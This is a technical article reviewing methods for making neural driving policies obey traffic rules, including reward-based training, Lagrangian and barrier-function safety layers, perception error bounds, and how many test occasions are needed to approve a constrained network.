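The division matters most when the four actions are almost equally good. If all four obey the rules and their rewards differ only in the third decimal place, GRPO stretches these differences to the same scale as the difference between obeying and breaking a rule, so the network makes a large update based on tiny differences in reward. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the differences stay small.

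The researchers tested each version on about 3,600 held-out images and reported a score from −1 to 1 for each rule. Subtracting the score from 1 and halving the result gives the violation rate, which the table shows as a percentage of the frames in which that rule applied.

| Rule | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Following distance | 12.7 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
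| Road-user priority | 100 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |

The overall violation rate fell from 7.1% to between 2.4% and 2.7%. Dr. GRPO had the lowest rate, but the differences between the algorithms were smaller than the variation between training runs. Dr. GRPO also omitted a term that kept the other two algorithms close to the original model, so its advantage on road-user priority may not come from omitting the division.

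The imitation-only model was a weak baseline. Its throttle was wrong by an average of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error was about the same size in almost every frame, which suggests it had barely learned to control its speed. The reinforcement learning stage also penalised the model for departing from the automated driver's actions, and more than halved this error. The researchers didn't train a version with the imitation penalty but without the rules, so some of the improvement in rule-following could come from better imitation.

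Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO version with one rule removed at a time. Without the road-user rule, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. But they rose almost as much, to 5.4%, when the researchers removed the speed rule instead, and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule. The road-user figures therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes.

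### Why following distance stayed hard

During training, violations of the following-distance rule fluctuated between 8% and 16% without settling under any of the algorithms. Removing the rule from the reward raised its violation rate in the test only from 5.9% to 8.0%. (The 5.9% doesn't match the 10.1% in the table above. The researchers may have divided by all frames in one case and only by the relevant ones in the other.)

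Dagda and colleagues point out that a safe gap depends on other vehicles, traffic lights and road conditions, which keep changing. Their way of scoring actions may be another cause. Braking at 3 metres per second squared for half a second adds less than 0.4 metres to the gap compared with not braking. If the car is already five metres too close, all four proposed actions may break the rule and score −1, in which case the scores don't favour braking. The road-user rule doesn't have this problem because it only requires the car to start slowing down, which a single action can do.

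A longer simulated drive would help, because several seconds of braking can restore the gap. But this model never drove, even in the test. Training projected each action only a short time ahead, then moved on to another recorded image.

### Learning the score instead of the rule

A network trained to maximise a score can raise the score without driving more safely. Dagda and colleagues trained and tested their model with the same logic program, using scene descriptions from the same vision-language model. If the vision-language model misses a pedestrian, the road-user rule doesn't apply in training, and the test doesn't count a violation.

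Their results for icy roads may contain an error of this kind. The imitation-only model obeyed the safe-speed rule in 43.6% of the icy-road frames, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. The researchers suggest that the automated driver had itself broken the rule. But they describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather, so the vision-language model may have mistaken wet roads for icy ones. CARLA provides the true road conditions, which the researchers could have used for an independent test.

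The rules also reward caution much more than progress. When driving straight, the Dr. GRPO version braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in only 4%, while the versions trained with the other two algorithms braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. Such caution could be sensible near pedestrians, but the reward doesn't include reaching the destination. T4PC's cars sometimes got stuck after similar training, and only a driving test could show whether this model would also get stuck.

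Planning benchmarks create the same risk when developers use their scores as training targets. NavSim's original score, for example, is

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two factors fall to zero for a serious failure, so good progress can't compensate for a crash in the same scene. But the formula has no term for traffic lights, so a planned path that runs a red light can get a full score if no other vehicle is close. Training on this score wouldn't discourage running red lights. A later version added traffic lights to the score.

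Averaging over scenes brings back the trade-off that multiplication removes within each scene. Suppose a network scores 0.90 in each of 1,000 scenes. After further training, it drives more boldly and scores 0.92 in 990 of them, but crashes in the other ten and scores zero. Its average rises to 0.911, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the network that crashes.

### Why an average limit can allow a rare severe violation

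A cost limit also applies to an average. Suppose one junction in 100 has a crossing hidden behind parked vans, and the network fails to yield at those junctions but nowhere else. Its average cost is 0.01 per junction, so with a limit of 0.01, the multiplier stops rising.

Discounting can hide even more because it reduces the cost of later violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision with a cost of 1 at step 300, which is 30 seconds into a drive at ten steps per second, adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, to the total. A policy could crash at that point in every drive and still satisfy a limit of 0.05.

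State-dependent multipliers address the first problem by replacing the single number λ with a function λ(s), which a second network learns. The multiplier keeps rising at the hidden crossing, where the cost stays above its limit, but can stay at zero on a clear road. This resembles giving each training example its own multiplier, but exactly the same state almost never recurs in driving, so the second network has to estimate the multiplier for new states from similar ones.

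Fischer and colleagues used this method to train a network for a simulated three-lane motorway. Their cost comes from a safety index, which rises as the gap to another vehicle shrinks and as the two get closer more quickly. A positive index means the state is unsafe. A simplified version with invented numbers is

index = 10 − gap in metres + closing speed in metres per second

With a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the index is −2, so the car is safe. At 8 metres per second, the index is +3, and the car must reduce it by at least a set amount at each step. Any shortfall counts as a cost. Very cautious driving can make the cost negative, but by no more than 0.1 per step, so the network can't improve its score much by being excessively careful.

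The learned multiplier also indicates how dangerous a state is. In theory, it is zero where the car is safe, positive at the edge of safety, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint, such as when the car is already too close to stop. In practice, Fischer and colleagues treat any value above a threshold as infinite.

By the end of training, the network failed less than half as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It still crashed or left the road in 30.8% of 1,000 test drives in light traffic and in 54.0% of drives in dense traffic.

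### Fewer crashes, more standing still

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The table gives percentages of drives. "Frozen" means the car ran out of time because it made too little progress.

| Method | Arrived | Violation | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 75.4 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
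| One Lagrange multiplier | 74.5 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| State-dependent multiplier | 64.4 | 13.6 | 22.1 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 92.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The single multiplier reduced violations by about 40%, but the car reached its destination no more often than when the penalties were in the reward. Most drives that would have ended in a violation now ended with the car standing still. This is usually safer than a collision, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction is also dangerous.

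The state-dependent multiplier did no better on violations, and its cars froze more often. This result comes from only one implementation, and the difference of 1.2 points in violations is within the reported variation. The method's main theoretical advantage is preventing the most severe violations, and a violation rate can't show whether it did that.

Li and colleagues' own method addresses rare failures by maximising the average of the worst 25% of outcomes. Suppose a drive scores 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for a collision. A bold network arrives in 95 drives out of 100 and crashes in five, while a cautious one always arrives but scores only 40 because it is slower. The bold network averages 45 overall and the cautious one 40, so the bold network scores better under ordinary reinforcement learning. But the bold network averages only 30 in its worst 25 drives, while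 the cautious one still averages 40, so the cautious network scores better under Li and colleagues' objective.

The method also corrects the chosen action before the car carries it out, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new objective.

### Multipliers that destabilise training

A Lagrangian method multiplies the cost gradient by the multiplier λ in each update, so a large λ makes the update large. If the reward and cost gradients both have a size of 1 and point the same way, the update has a size of 6 when λ is 5 and 201 when λ is 200. At the same learning rate, the second step is more than 30 times as long.

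Updates to the multiplier λ become noisier as violations get rarer. If a network breaks a rule in one drive out of 1,000, about 77% of batches of 256 drives contain no violation. λ then drifts down for several rounds and jumps when a violation appears. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also says that methods that limit total cost are unstable during training and need many sample drives.

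Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this instability in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* when they trained networks to follow a path while avoiding obstacles. With two Lagrangian methods, the size of the updates surged, and both the path-following error and the share of unsafe states oscillated. They attribute this to the multiplier, which can rise but never fall in their formulation, as also happens when a rule loss has a limit of zero.

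Their alternative has no multiplier. It introduces a budget z for the total error in following the path and trains the network to minimise the larger of two numbers:

max(worst safety value during the drive, total path error − z)

The safety value is positive when the car is too close to an obstacle and zero or negative when it is safe. Each training update compares the worst safety value with the path error minus its budget, and tries to reduce whichever is larger. Suppose the budget is 10. If the path error is 12 and the worst safety value is −0.3, the update works on following the path, because 2 is larger than −0.3. If the path error is 9 and the worst safety value is 0.5, it works on safety, because 0.5 is larger than −1. The update never uses a growing weight.

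The method trains a network to drive with many different budgets. On the road, a search finds the smallest budget for which a second network predicts that the car will stay safe, with a small margin for error. The search takes about 2.5 milliseconds per step. The method is named after the epigraph, the region on or above a function's graph, because the budget, z, is an upper bound on the path error.

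The method also measures safety by the worst moment of a drive instead of a sum over the whole drive, so safe driving at other times can't cancel out a near-collision. But it relies on the second network's estimate of that worst moment, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained networks in six scenarios in which a real car responded to simulated traffic. The epigraph method met the safety requirements in all six. The Lagrangian method based on PPO met them in two, and the one based on DDPG met them in four, as did a conventional controller without learning.

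This is limited evidence that the epigraph method is better. The researchers trained every network with a single random seed, and in the comparison they ran each method once per scenario. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between seeds, so training with another seed might produce a better Lagrangian network or a worse epigraph one. They repeated one scenario three times with the epigraph method and got similar paths, but this only shows that the same trained network behaves consistently.

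They also didn't compare their method with simpler ways to stabilise a multiplier. A PI controller could slow the multiplier's rise, and dividing the combined update by 1 + λ would stop the update from growing with the multiplier. Dagda and colleagues' results suggest that multipliers aren't the only cause of oscillation, because following-distance violations kept fluctuating even when they trained without a multiplier.

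### What simulated driving costs, and what it leaves out

Yang and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds of training. In each round for lane changes and overtaking, 256 simulated cars drove for 256 steps of 0.05 seconds. That adds up to about 6.6 billion steps, or more than ten years of driving.

Even checking for collisions becomes slow at this scale. The researchers' faster method compares 65,536 pairs of shapes in about one second, while a standard solver takes five. Each simulated car needs four comparisons per step, so collision checks for the whole run would take roughly four and a half days with the faster method and 23 days with the standard one.

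These simulations didn't produce camera images. A network that drives from a camera needs a new image at every step, because its own actions change the view. Producing 6.6 billion images at 1,000 per second would take about 76 days. Dagda and colleagues avoided generating new images by reusing recorded ones and projecting each action only a short way ahead. This let them train on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, but the training didn't include the later consequences of the model's actions.

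Simulated drivers also behave in predictable ways that a network can exploit. In Fischer and colleagues' tests, the other drivers never changed lanes and reacted to the car only after it entered their lane. Li and colleagues' simulated drivers predict collisions two seconds ahead and yield according to who has priority. A network could learn to pull out in front of simulated drivers because they always brake in time, and then pull out in front of a human driver who isn't looking.

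Even within the same simulator, a modest change in driving conditions can cause many more violations. When Li and colleagues moved their networks from ordinary traffic to left turns across denser traffic, the violation rate of the network trained with one multiplier rose from 12.4% to 23.1%.

Yang and colleagues suggest varying the car's mass and tyre stiffness during training so that the network learns to handle different vehicles. They also suggest using real driving data to correct the simulator. These changes could reduce errors in how the simulated car moves, but they wouldn't make the other drivers more realistic.

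It also wouldn't teach the network to cope with perception errors. Fischer, Li, Yan, Yang and their colleagues all gave their networks the positions and speeds of other vehicles as numbers, and Yang and colleagues also assumed that vehicles share this information without delay or loss. A car that relies on cameras has to estimate positions and speeds, and a constraint that works with exact positions may fail when the network places a pedestrian two metres too far away.

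## Enforcing rules in the output layer, and what perception errors do to the guarantee

Training with a rule loss makes violations rarer, but the network can still produce any output. A safety layer blocks any output that breaks the stated constraints, just as the solver removed contradictory labels on ROAD-R. In a car, the layer limits steering and acceleration, and its guarantee depends on how accurate its information about the road is.

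### Confining the output to a safe range

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, designed a network called ConstraintNet and applied it to the part of adaptive cruise control that follows the car ahead. For each input, a separate calculation supplies a safe range of accelerations, from a_min to a_max. The network produces two positive weights that add up to 1, and the last layer combines them:

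acceleration = w₁ × a_min + w₂ × a_max

Suppose the range is −3.5 to 0.8 metres per second squared, and the weights on its lower and upper limits are 0.3 and 0.7. The acceleration is then −0.49. A weighted average of two limits lies between them, so the output stays in the range whatever the network has learned. This holds even before training, so a network can learn by driving in a simulator without crashing, provided the range is right.

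The network also receives the range as an input. Without it, a change in the range would change the answer even when the old answer was still allowed. If the upper limit fell to 0.2, for example, the same weights would give −0.91 instead of −0.49. When training on recorded answers, the researchers pair each one with many ranges that contain it, so that the network learns to give the same answer for all of them. Recorded answers that break the rule can't be used this way, because no correct range contains them.

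The method extends to other shapes by using one weight per corner, so a developer could confine a planned position to a triangle. Unlike T4PC's rules, it can also handle a choice between separate regions, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The network predicts one output in each region and a probability for each, and these probabilities determine the choice.

The more common design is a projection, which moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted one. In the published version of the paper (2021), Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues object that a projection puts every corrected output on the edge of the permitted region and takes much longer to compute. At a red light, a projection would turn any acceleration above −0.25 into exactly −0.25, while ConstraintNet could learn to brake at −0.40. They report that ConstraintNet improved performance in car following and in locating facial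 features.

Its guarantee depends on how the developer calculates the range. Brosowsky and colleagues set a_max so that the car can still brake in time if the vehicle ahead keeps its current acceleration. If that vehicle suddenly brakes harder, a_max will have been too high. For a_min, they suggest the strongest braking that the international standard for adaptive cruise control allows at the current speed. An emergency may require harder braking than that, in which case no value in the range is safe.

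### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function is a function of the vehicle's state that is non-negative where the state is safe and yields a limit on the control that keeps it so. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, write the condition for a barrier function b as

rate of change of b ≥ −κ × b

where κ is a positive rate that the developer chooses or the network learns. Far from danger, b may fall quickly. As b approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all.

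Suppose a stationary obstacle is d metres ahead and the car must stay at least 5 metres away. The barrier function is b = d − 5. The distance shrinks at the car's speed v, so with κ = 0.5 the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 5)

The car may travel at up to 10 metres per second when the obstacle is 25 metres away, 5 metres per second at 15 metres and 1 metre per second at 7 metres. If it always drives at the limit, the gap to the 5-metre line halves about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero.

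A higher rate κ lets the car drive faster and brake later. With κ = 1, the speed limit at 15 metres is 10 metres per second, but staying within it requires braking at 10 metres per second squared, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. With κ = 0.5, the required braking at the same distance is 2.5 metres per second squared.

A car can't change its speed instantly, so the layer has to limit acceleration. It does this by applying the condition a second time, to the gap between the speed limit and the current speed. With a rate of 1 for this second step:

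acceleration ≤ −0.5v + 0.5(d − 5) − v

At 15 metres and 4 metres per second, this gives −2 + 5 − 4 = −1, so the car must already be braking even though it is still below the speed limit. The guarantee only applies if the car starts inside the safe region, so it doesn't cover a car that is already going too fast when it first detects the obstacle.

### Training the network with the barrier in place

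Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, put such conditions at the end of a camera-based driving network. For each image, the car does the following:

1. The network estimates the car's speed, steering angle and position in the lane, and the position of an obstacle.
2. It proposes an acceleration and a steering rate.
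3. It chooses the barrier's rates for this scene, because fixed rates tend to keep a car needlessly far from obstacles.
4. A quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits, finds the command closest to the proposal that satisfies the barrier conditions.

The last step, a layer called BarrierNet, is differentiable, so training can adjust everything before it. But when the barrier overrides the network's proposal, the loss on the final command may not correct that proposal. In a simplified case with acceleration alone, if the network proposes 0.5 and the barrier's limit is −1, the output is −1. It would also be −1 if the proposal were 0.4, so the gradient with respect to the proposal is zero. The loss can then change the barrier's rates but can't train the network to propose braking. Xiao and colleagues also train the estimates of speed and steering directly,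 and the proposal comes from those estimates, so it can still improve.

They started from about two hours of real driving and used VISTA, a simulator that renders new viewpoints from recorded drives, to produce a training set of around 400,000 images. A conventional controller with access to the true positions provided the correct commands. The networks then drove in VISTA past an obstacle:

| | Crash rate | Closest distance to the obstacle |
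|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer with positions estimated from the camera | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer with true positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, and using exact positions removed nearly nine-tenths of the remaining crashes. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position did the most harm because they can make the car choose the wrong side to pass on. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the last 3% may come from differences between the real and assumed vehicle dynamics and the short gaps between control updates.

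They describe their system as "safety guaranteed", which is hard to reconcile with its 28% crash rate. The mathematics guarantees only that the car avoids the obstacle's estimated position, which may differ from its real position.

They also tested the network on a full-size car at a snow-covered site. Most obstacles were virtual ones added to the camera image, but a few tests used a real parked car. In the examples they show, the barrier kept the car further from obstacles and closer to the road in sharp turns, but they don't report crash rates for these tests.

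### When no command satisfies every constraint

Sometimes the quadratic program has no solution. If the barrier requires braking at 10 metres per second squared and the brakes can only manage 8, no command satisfies both constraints. Xiao and colleagues avoid this in training by removing the control limits, which they restore afterwards. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar input can still make the program unsolvable, and propose another barrier function to keep the car out of such situations.

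Constraints can also conflict with each other, leaving no command that satisfies them all. Wong and colleagues measured how often this happened to a robot with noisy controls in a simulated 2D space with three round obstacles. BarrierNet found a command at every step in only 44% of 100 runs. Letting it exceed a constraint raised this to 83%, but turned the constraint back into a penalty. The researchers don't report the same measurement for their driving test, so these figures don't show how often a car would be left without a command.

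PoSafeNet avoids this problem by applying the constraints one at a time, from the lowest priority to the highest. Suppose the network proposes a steering value of 0, where positive values mean left. An obstacle on the right requires at least 0.3, and the left edge of the lane allows at most 0.1. BarrierNet would have no solution. PoSafeNet first applies the lane rule, which 0 already satisfies, then the obstacle rule, which raises the value to 0.3. The car leaves its lane and misses the obstacle. In the opposite order, the obstacle rule would raise the value to 0.3, then the lane rule would lower it to 0.1, and the car would hit the obstacle.

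As in a rulebook, the developer can leave some rules unranked. PoSafeNet ranks avoiding the obstacle above staying within either edge of the lane, but doesn't rank the two edge rules against each other. Its several output branches apply the unranked rules in different orders, and it learns either to select one branch or to mix their commands.

Wong and colleagues tested the method in VISTA with two obstacles in the car's path, over 100 drives:

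| Safety layer | Drives without a collision | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 2% |
| BarrierNet, obstacle and lane rules | 0% | 0% |
| BarrierNet, obstacle rule only | 100% | 29% |
| DFBNet (an earlier barrier layer), both rules | 100% | 38% |
| PoSafeNet, one branch selected | 100% | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, branches mixed | 100% | 20% |
| PoSafeNet, lane ranked above obstacle | 41% | 0% |

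The ranking matters, since reversing it caused crashes in 59% of drives. But BarrierNet also avoided collisions once the researchers dropped the lane rule, and DFBNet did so with the rule in place. PoSafeNet's advantage is that its mixed version spent less time out of the lane, though it was still outside for a fifth of the drive. The test had no oncoming traffic, so it couldn't show the crashes that leaving the lane could cause on a two-way road.

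PoSafeNet always returns a command partly because its formula leaves out the limits of the brakes and steering. In the earlier conflict, it would command braking at 10 metres per second squared, although the brakes can only reach 8. When a program has no solution, the failure at least reveals the problem to the developer and can trigger a fallback such as full braking.

The formal guarantee is that a rule gives way only to a higher-ranked one, provided that unranked rules don't conflict. The rules for the left and right edges of a lane do conflict, because one pushes the car right and the other pushes it left. Wong and colleagues accept that the driving task may not meet these conditions and call its safety guarantees empirical.

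### When the camera is four metres out

All of these layers calculate their limits from an estimate of the scene. Take the earlier speed limit, and suppose the camera puts the obstacle at 15 metres when it is really at 11. The layer allows

0.5 × (15 − 5) = 5 metres per second

but the safe limit is

0.5 × (11 − 5) = 3 metres per second

The guarantee has failed even though the layer solved its problem correctly. If the camera keeps overestimating the distance by 4 metres, a car driving at the permitted speed crosses the 5-metre line after about 1.8 seconds, still moving at 2 metres per second. It would eventually stop about 1 metre from the obstacle, because the 5-metre margin is larger than the error. With an error of 6 metres, it would hit the obstacle.

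A developer who knows that the estimate is never more than 4 metres too high can subtract that bound:

v ≤ 0.5 × (15 − 4 − 5) = 3 metres per second

This restores the guarantee for every error up to 4 metres, but it makes the car drive more slowly than necessary when the camera is right. An obstacle that really is 15 metres away would allow 5 metres per second, but the car drives at 3. If the error bound were 12 metres, the formula would give −1, and the car couldn't move forward.

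The central difficulty of perception-based control is choosing a bound on perception error. A small bound leaves some errors uncovered, while one that covers every conceivable error may stop the car from driving. More accurate perception makes the choice easier, but the developer still has to know how large the errors can be, including in conditions nobody has tested.

A distance bound also can't help when the network misses an obstacle entirely, because there is no distance to subtract from. Nor can it help when the network classifies a red light as green, because that isn't an error in distance. A developer can require the car to brake unless the network is nearly certain that the light is green. The car will then brake at some green lights, where the driver behind may not expect it.

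### Where an error bound comes from

Researchers have handled errors in learned perception in two broad ways. Some treat the estimate as exact and hope the errors stay small, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. Others build a bound on the errors into the controller. An early example is the "measurement-robust" control barrier function that Sarah Dean and colleagues proposed in 2021. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), who cite this work in *VISION-SLS*, write that most earlier methods with guarantees were limited to simple systems with few variables, or designed the estimator and the controller separately.

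To set a bound, a developer needs cases in which both the estimate and the truth are known. The simplest bound is the largest error in the sample, but later errors may be larger. Conformal prediction gives a bound that holds with a stated probability. If 999 recorded errors are sorted by size, a new error will be no larger than the 950th smallest at least 95% of the time, provided the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones. Other methods analyse the network mathematically and can be rigorous, but Leeman and colleagues warn that they tend to produce bounds too cautious to be useful.

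A single bound for all scenes is also wasteful. If the worst error is 1 metre in clear view and 6 metres behind an obstruction, the speed limit at an estimated 15 metres should be 4.5 metres per second in the first case and 2 in the second. VISION-SLS learns a bound that varies in this way:

1. DINOv2, a pretrained image network, converts each camera image into a long list of features.
2. A smaller network, which the researchers train, reduces the features to a few numbers that should match the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading.
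3. The researchers compare these numbers with the values that the true state should produce, and record the largest gap for each image.
4. They fit a smooth curve above the gaps as a function of the state. A few outliers may lie above it, at a price.

A planner then computes a tube around the planned path, which contains every state the vehicle could be in if all errors stay within their bounds, and requires the whole tube to avoid the obstacles. It also prefers paths where the bound is small, which keeps the tube narrow. In a simulated car park with a nearly opaque patch in the middle, the planned path went around the patch to keep the car in clear view.

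### What lies behind 100% safety

Leeman and colleagues report that VISION-SLS was safe in 100% of drives in a car task that used 64 lidar measurements as input and no camera images. They compare this with 93% for a method that Shuo Yang, George Pappas and colleagues published in 2023, but they took that figure from the earlier publication and did not run the two methods side by side. They state that their guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid.

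Their camera-based car test is more relevant to driving. The table covers 750 simulated drives per method, from 15 starting positions:

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| VISION-SLS | 98.5% | 1.6% |
| Estimate treated as exact when planning | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Path chosen for a clear view, but no safety margin | 48.1% | 55.9% |

VISION-SLS broke a constraint in about 12 drives. One likely reason is that the error bound doesn't cover every state. In a separate test, a bound fitted to 500 calibration points covered 99% of the states. In the other 1%, the error was larger than the controller assumes.

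The set-up was also much easier than driving on a road. The camera looked down on the car park from above, and the obstacles didn't move. The network only had to locate the car, because the planner already had the obstacles' positions. The guarantee would therefore not cover a pedestrian who wasn't in the plan. Planning took 3.6 seconds for a manoeuvre lasting 4.5 seconds, which is acceptable in a car park but too slow to react to someone stepping into the road.

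A small physical robot with its own camera used the method to complete three runs in an office without a collision. This shows that the method can run on real hardware, but three runs are far too few to assess rare failures.

### Scenes outside the calibration data

Suppose the developer set the bound at 4 metres, the largest error measured on dry roads, but in fog the camera reads 15 metres when the true distance is 8. After subtracting the 4-metre bound, the layer allows 3 metres per second, twice the safe limit of 1.5. The 5-metre margin absorbs the 3 metres of error that the bound doesn't cover, so a car approaching a stationary obstacle would still stop 2 metres short. If the uncovered error exceeded 5 metres, the car would hit the obstacle. The layer would give no warning in either case, because its calculation is the same whether or not the bound is valid.

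Leeman and colleagues say their bound is most reliable close to the calibration data. For a new environment, they recommend recalibrating the bound without retraining the network. This takes little data, since 50 points were enough to cover 91% of states in the car park and 250 covered 97%. But those points came from the same car park, and fog or snow may need a separate sample.

Recalibration also requires the true positions. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory setup that can provide them. Motion-capture cameras track small robot cars while the cars' barrier-based controllers receive camera and lidar data from a simulated city. On a road, precise satellite positioning can locate the test car, but not a pedestrian who isn't carrying a receiver.

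A developer could add a program that detects unfamiliar scenes and slows the car or increases the bound. This would help with obvious changes such as heavy snow, but it is less likely to help when the scene looks ordinary and the network is badly wrong. The program would need calibrating too. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that their network needs better estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Correcting commands while the car drives

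A developer can also leave the network unchanged and correct its commands from outside. Toledo's program for this, M4PC, checks the rules against scene graphs, and he reports that it reduced infractions in three driving systems with different designs.

Correcting the network's output has several advantages over retraining. It needs no access to the network's weights, so it can work with a system bought from another company. A developer can change a rule without another training run. The correction program can also store earlier frames, so it could enforce "stop, then proceed", which T4PC can only approximate.

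The main cost is delay, because the program has to build a new scene graph before it can correct a command. In the example with an obstacle at 15 metres, the car moves closer while the program is still working on the old image. If the delay is t seconds, the speed limit becomes

v ≤ 5 / (1 + 0.5t)

A 0.2-second delay lowers the limit from 5 to about 4.5 metres per second, and a one-second delay lowers it to 3.3. Toledo's fine-tuned vision-language model needed 5.4 seconds per image, which would lower the limit to about 1.4 metres per second, or walking pace.

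Training should work well with a correction program because it leaves fewer violations for the program to catch. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Suppose a trained network would run 6 red lights in 100, and the correction program misreads 10 lights in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the car runs fewer than one light in 100. If both fail at the same lights, the car could still run all six. A program that uses a different sensor or a map of traffic lights would be less likely to fail at the same lights as the network.

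The network and the safety layer can also interfere with each other. If a correction stops the car at an unusual distance from the junction, the network receives a view that may be missing from its training data, and it may command the car to drive off as soon as the correction ends. Training with the safety layer in place exposes the network to these effects, but it can also hide the fact that the network keeps proposing dangerous commands. Developers can check for this by recording each proposed command alongside the corrected one. If the safety layer has to override the network at most red lights, stopping at them depends almost entirely on the safety layer's ability to recognise a red light.

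## Deciding whether the constrained model is safer

Before a retrained network goes into cars, someone has to approve it. That person must decide whether it breaks the rules less often than the old network and whether it has become worse at anything else. The following test can answer both questions, provided that the developer and the approver agree on the limits before anyone sees a result:

1. List the rules to test, including some that played no part in the retraining, and set the highest acceptable violation rate for each.
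2. Set a limit for each side effect, such as collisions or time spent standing still.
3. Train a comparison network on the same extra data for the same number of passes, without the rule losses.
4. Let the new network, the comparison network and the original network drive the same routes, in places where none of them trained. This has to be a closed-loop test, because recorded frames can't show whether a car stops in time.
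5. For each rule in each test area, divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which the rule applied.
6. Approve the new network only if it meets every limit in every area.

Comparing the constrained network with the original shows whether the release would make the cars safer, and comparing it with the comparison network shows whether the rule losses caused the improvement. Both tests are necessary because further training can itself do harm. TCP's comparison networks drove worse the longer they were fine-tuned, so a constrained network could beat its comparison network and still be worse than the one already on the road.

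The comparison network should also receive any altered frames. If the developer used masking, training another network with masking alone would separate the effect of masking from that of the rule losses. Developers often train several networks and keep the best, but they should choose it by its results on validation routes, because if they choose the network with the fewest violations on the test routes, its score there will be partly luck.

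### Counting red lights instead of frames

An occasion is one continuous period in which a rule applies. Suppose a car meets ten red lights, waits for 60 seconds at nine of them and drives through the tenth in three seconds. At two frames per second, it obeys the rule in 1,080 frames and breaks it in six, so its violation rate is 0.6% per frame but 10% per occasion.

A rate per kilometre has a similar flaw, because adding motorway driving to the test lowers it. A rate per drive falls when a car gets stuck early and never reaches the later traffic lights.

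The test should also measure what the rule is meant to achieve. A car can brake as hard as T4PC's red-light rule requires in every frame and still cross the line. A better test uses the simulator's records to check whether the car crossed the line on red, and at what speed. This also keeps the test independent of the program that checked compliance with the rule in training, which may have errors that the network has learned.

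Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that if a car crashes or gets stuck partway through a manoeuvre, nobody can tell whether it would have obeyed the sign. An approver should therefore report these unfinished drives separately and not count them as obedience.

### How many red lights are enough

If a network runs a fraction p of red lights, the chance that it stops at all of n independent ones is

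(1 − p)ⁿ

If a network violates a rule in 1% of cases, its chance of passing a test of 300 independent cases with no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A test with no violations therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a network with that rate would pass about 22% of the time.

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about ten times as many lights. The table gives the number needed at 95% confidence, depending on how many violations the test allows:

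| Violations allowed | Lights needed to show a rate below 1% | Lights needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The developer must choose a row before the test. If the developer plans for 2,995 lights and extends the test to 4,740 after seeing a violation, the network gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%. If the developer retrains the network on the lights it failed, the next test needs new lights.

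A network that meets the limit can still fail the test. One that runs 0.05% of red lights, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test with 2,995 lights and no violations allowed. Allowing two violations in 6,300 lights raises the chance to about 39%. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs a network with a violation rate far below the limit, or a much longer test.

Comparing two networks can take even more lights. To have an 80% chance of detecting that retraining halved the rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, the developer would need to test each network at roughly 23,500 lights.

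Reporting eight rules separately in each of six towns makes 48 combinations, which require about 144,000 occasions at 2,995 each. This is feasible in a simulator but very slow on a road. The approver can reduce the total by accepting a looser limit for minor rules. Pooling the towns would reduce it more, but could hide a failure in one town, like T4PC's in Town 07.

Requiring all 48 results to pass doesn't make an unsafe network more likely to pass. But if the developer searches 48 comparisons for signs of harm at the usual 5% threshold, about two will look significant even if nothing has changed. The developer should repeat any significant comparisons on new scenes before deciding whether the harm is real or due to chance.

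### Why five runs are not five pieces of evidence

These calculations assume that the occasions are independent. If low sun hides a traffic light from the camera, a network that runs the light once will probably run it on every repeat, so five drives past that light provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

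Here n is the total number of occasions, m is the number at each location, and ρ measures how similar the results at one location are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). TrafficSignBench's 200 drives per scenario type use only 20 maps, with ten variants of each. If a planner broke no rule in 200 completed drives, the highest violation rate consistent with that result would be:

| Similarity (ρ) | Effective number of drives | Highest rate at 95% confidence |
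|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

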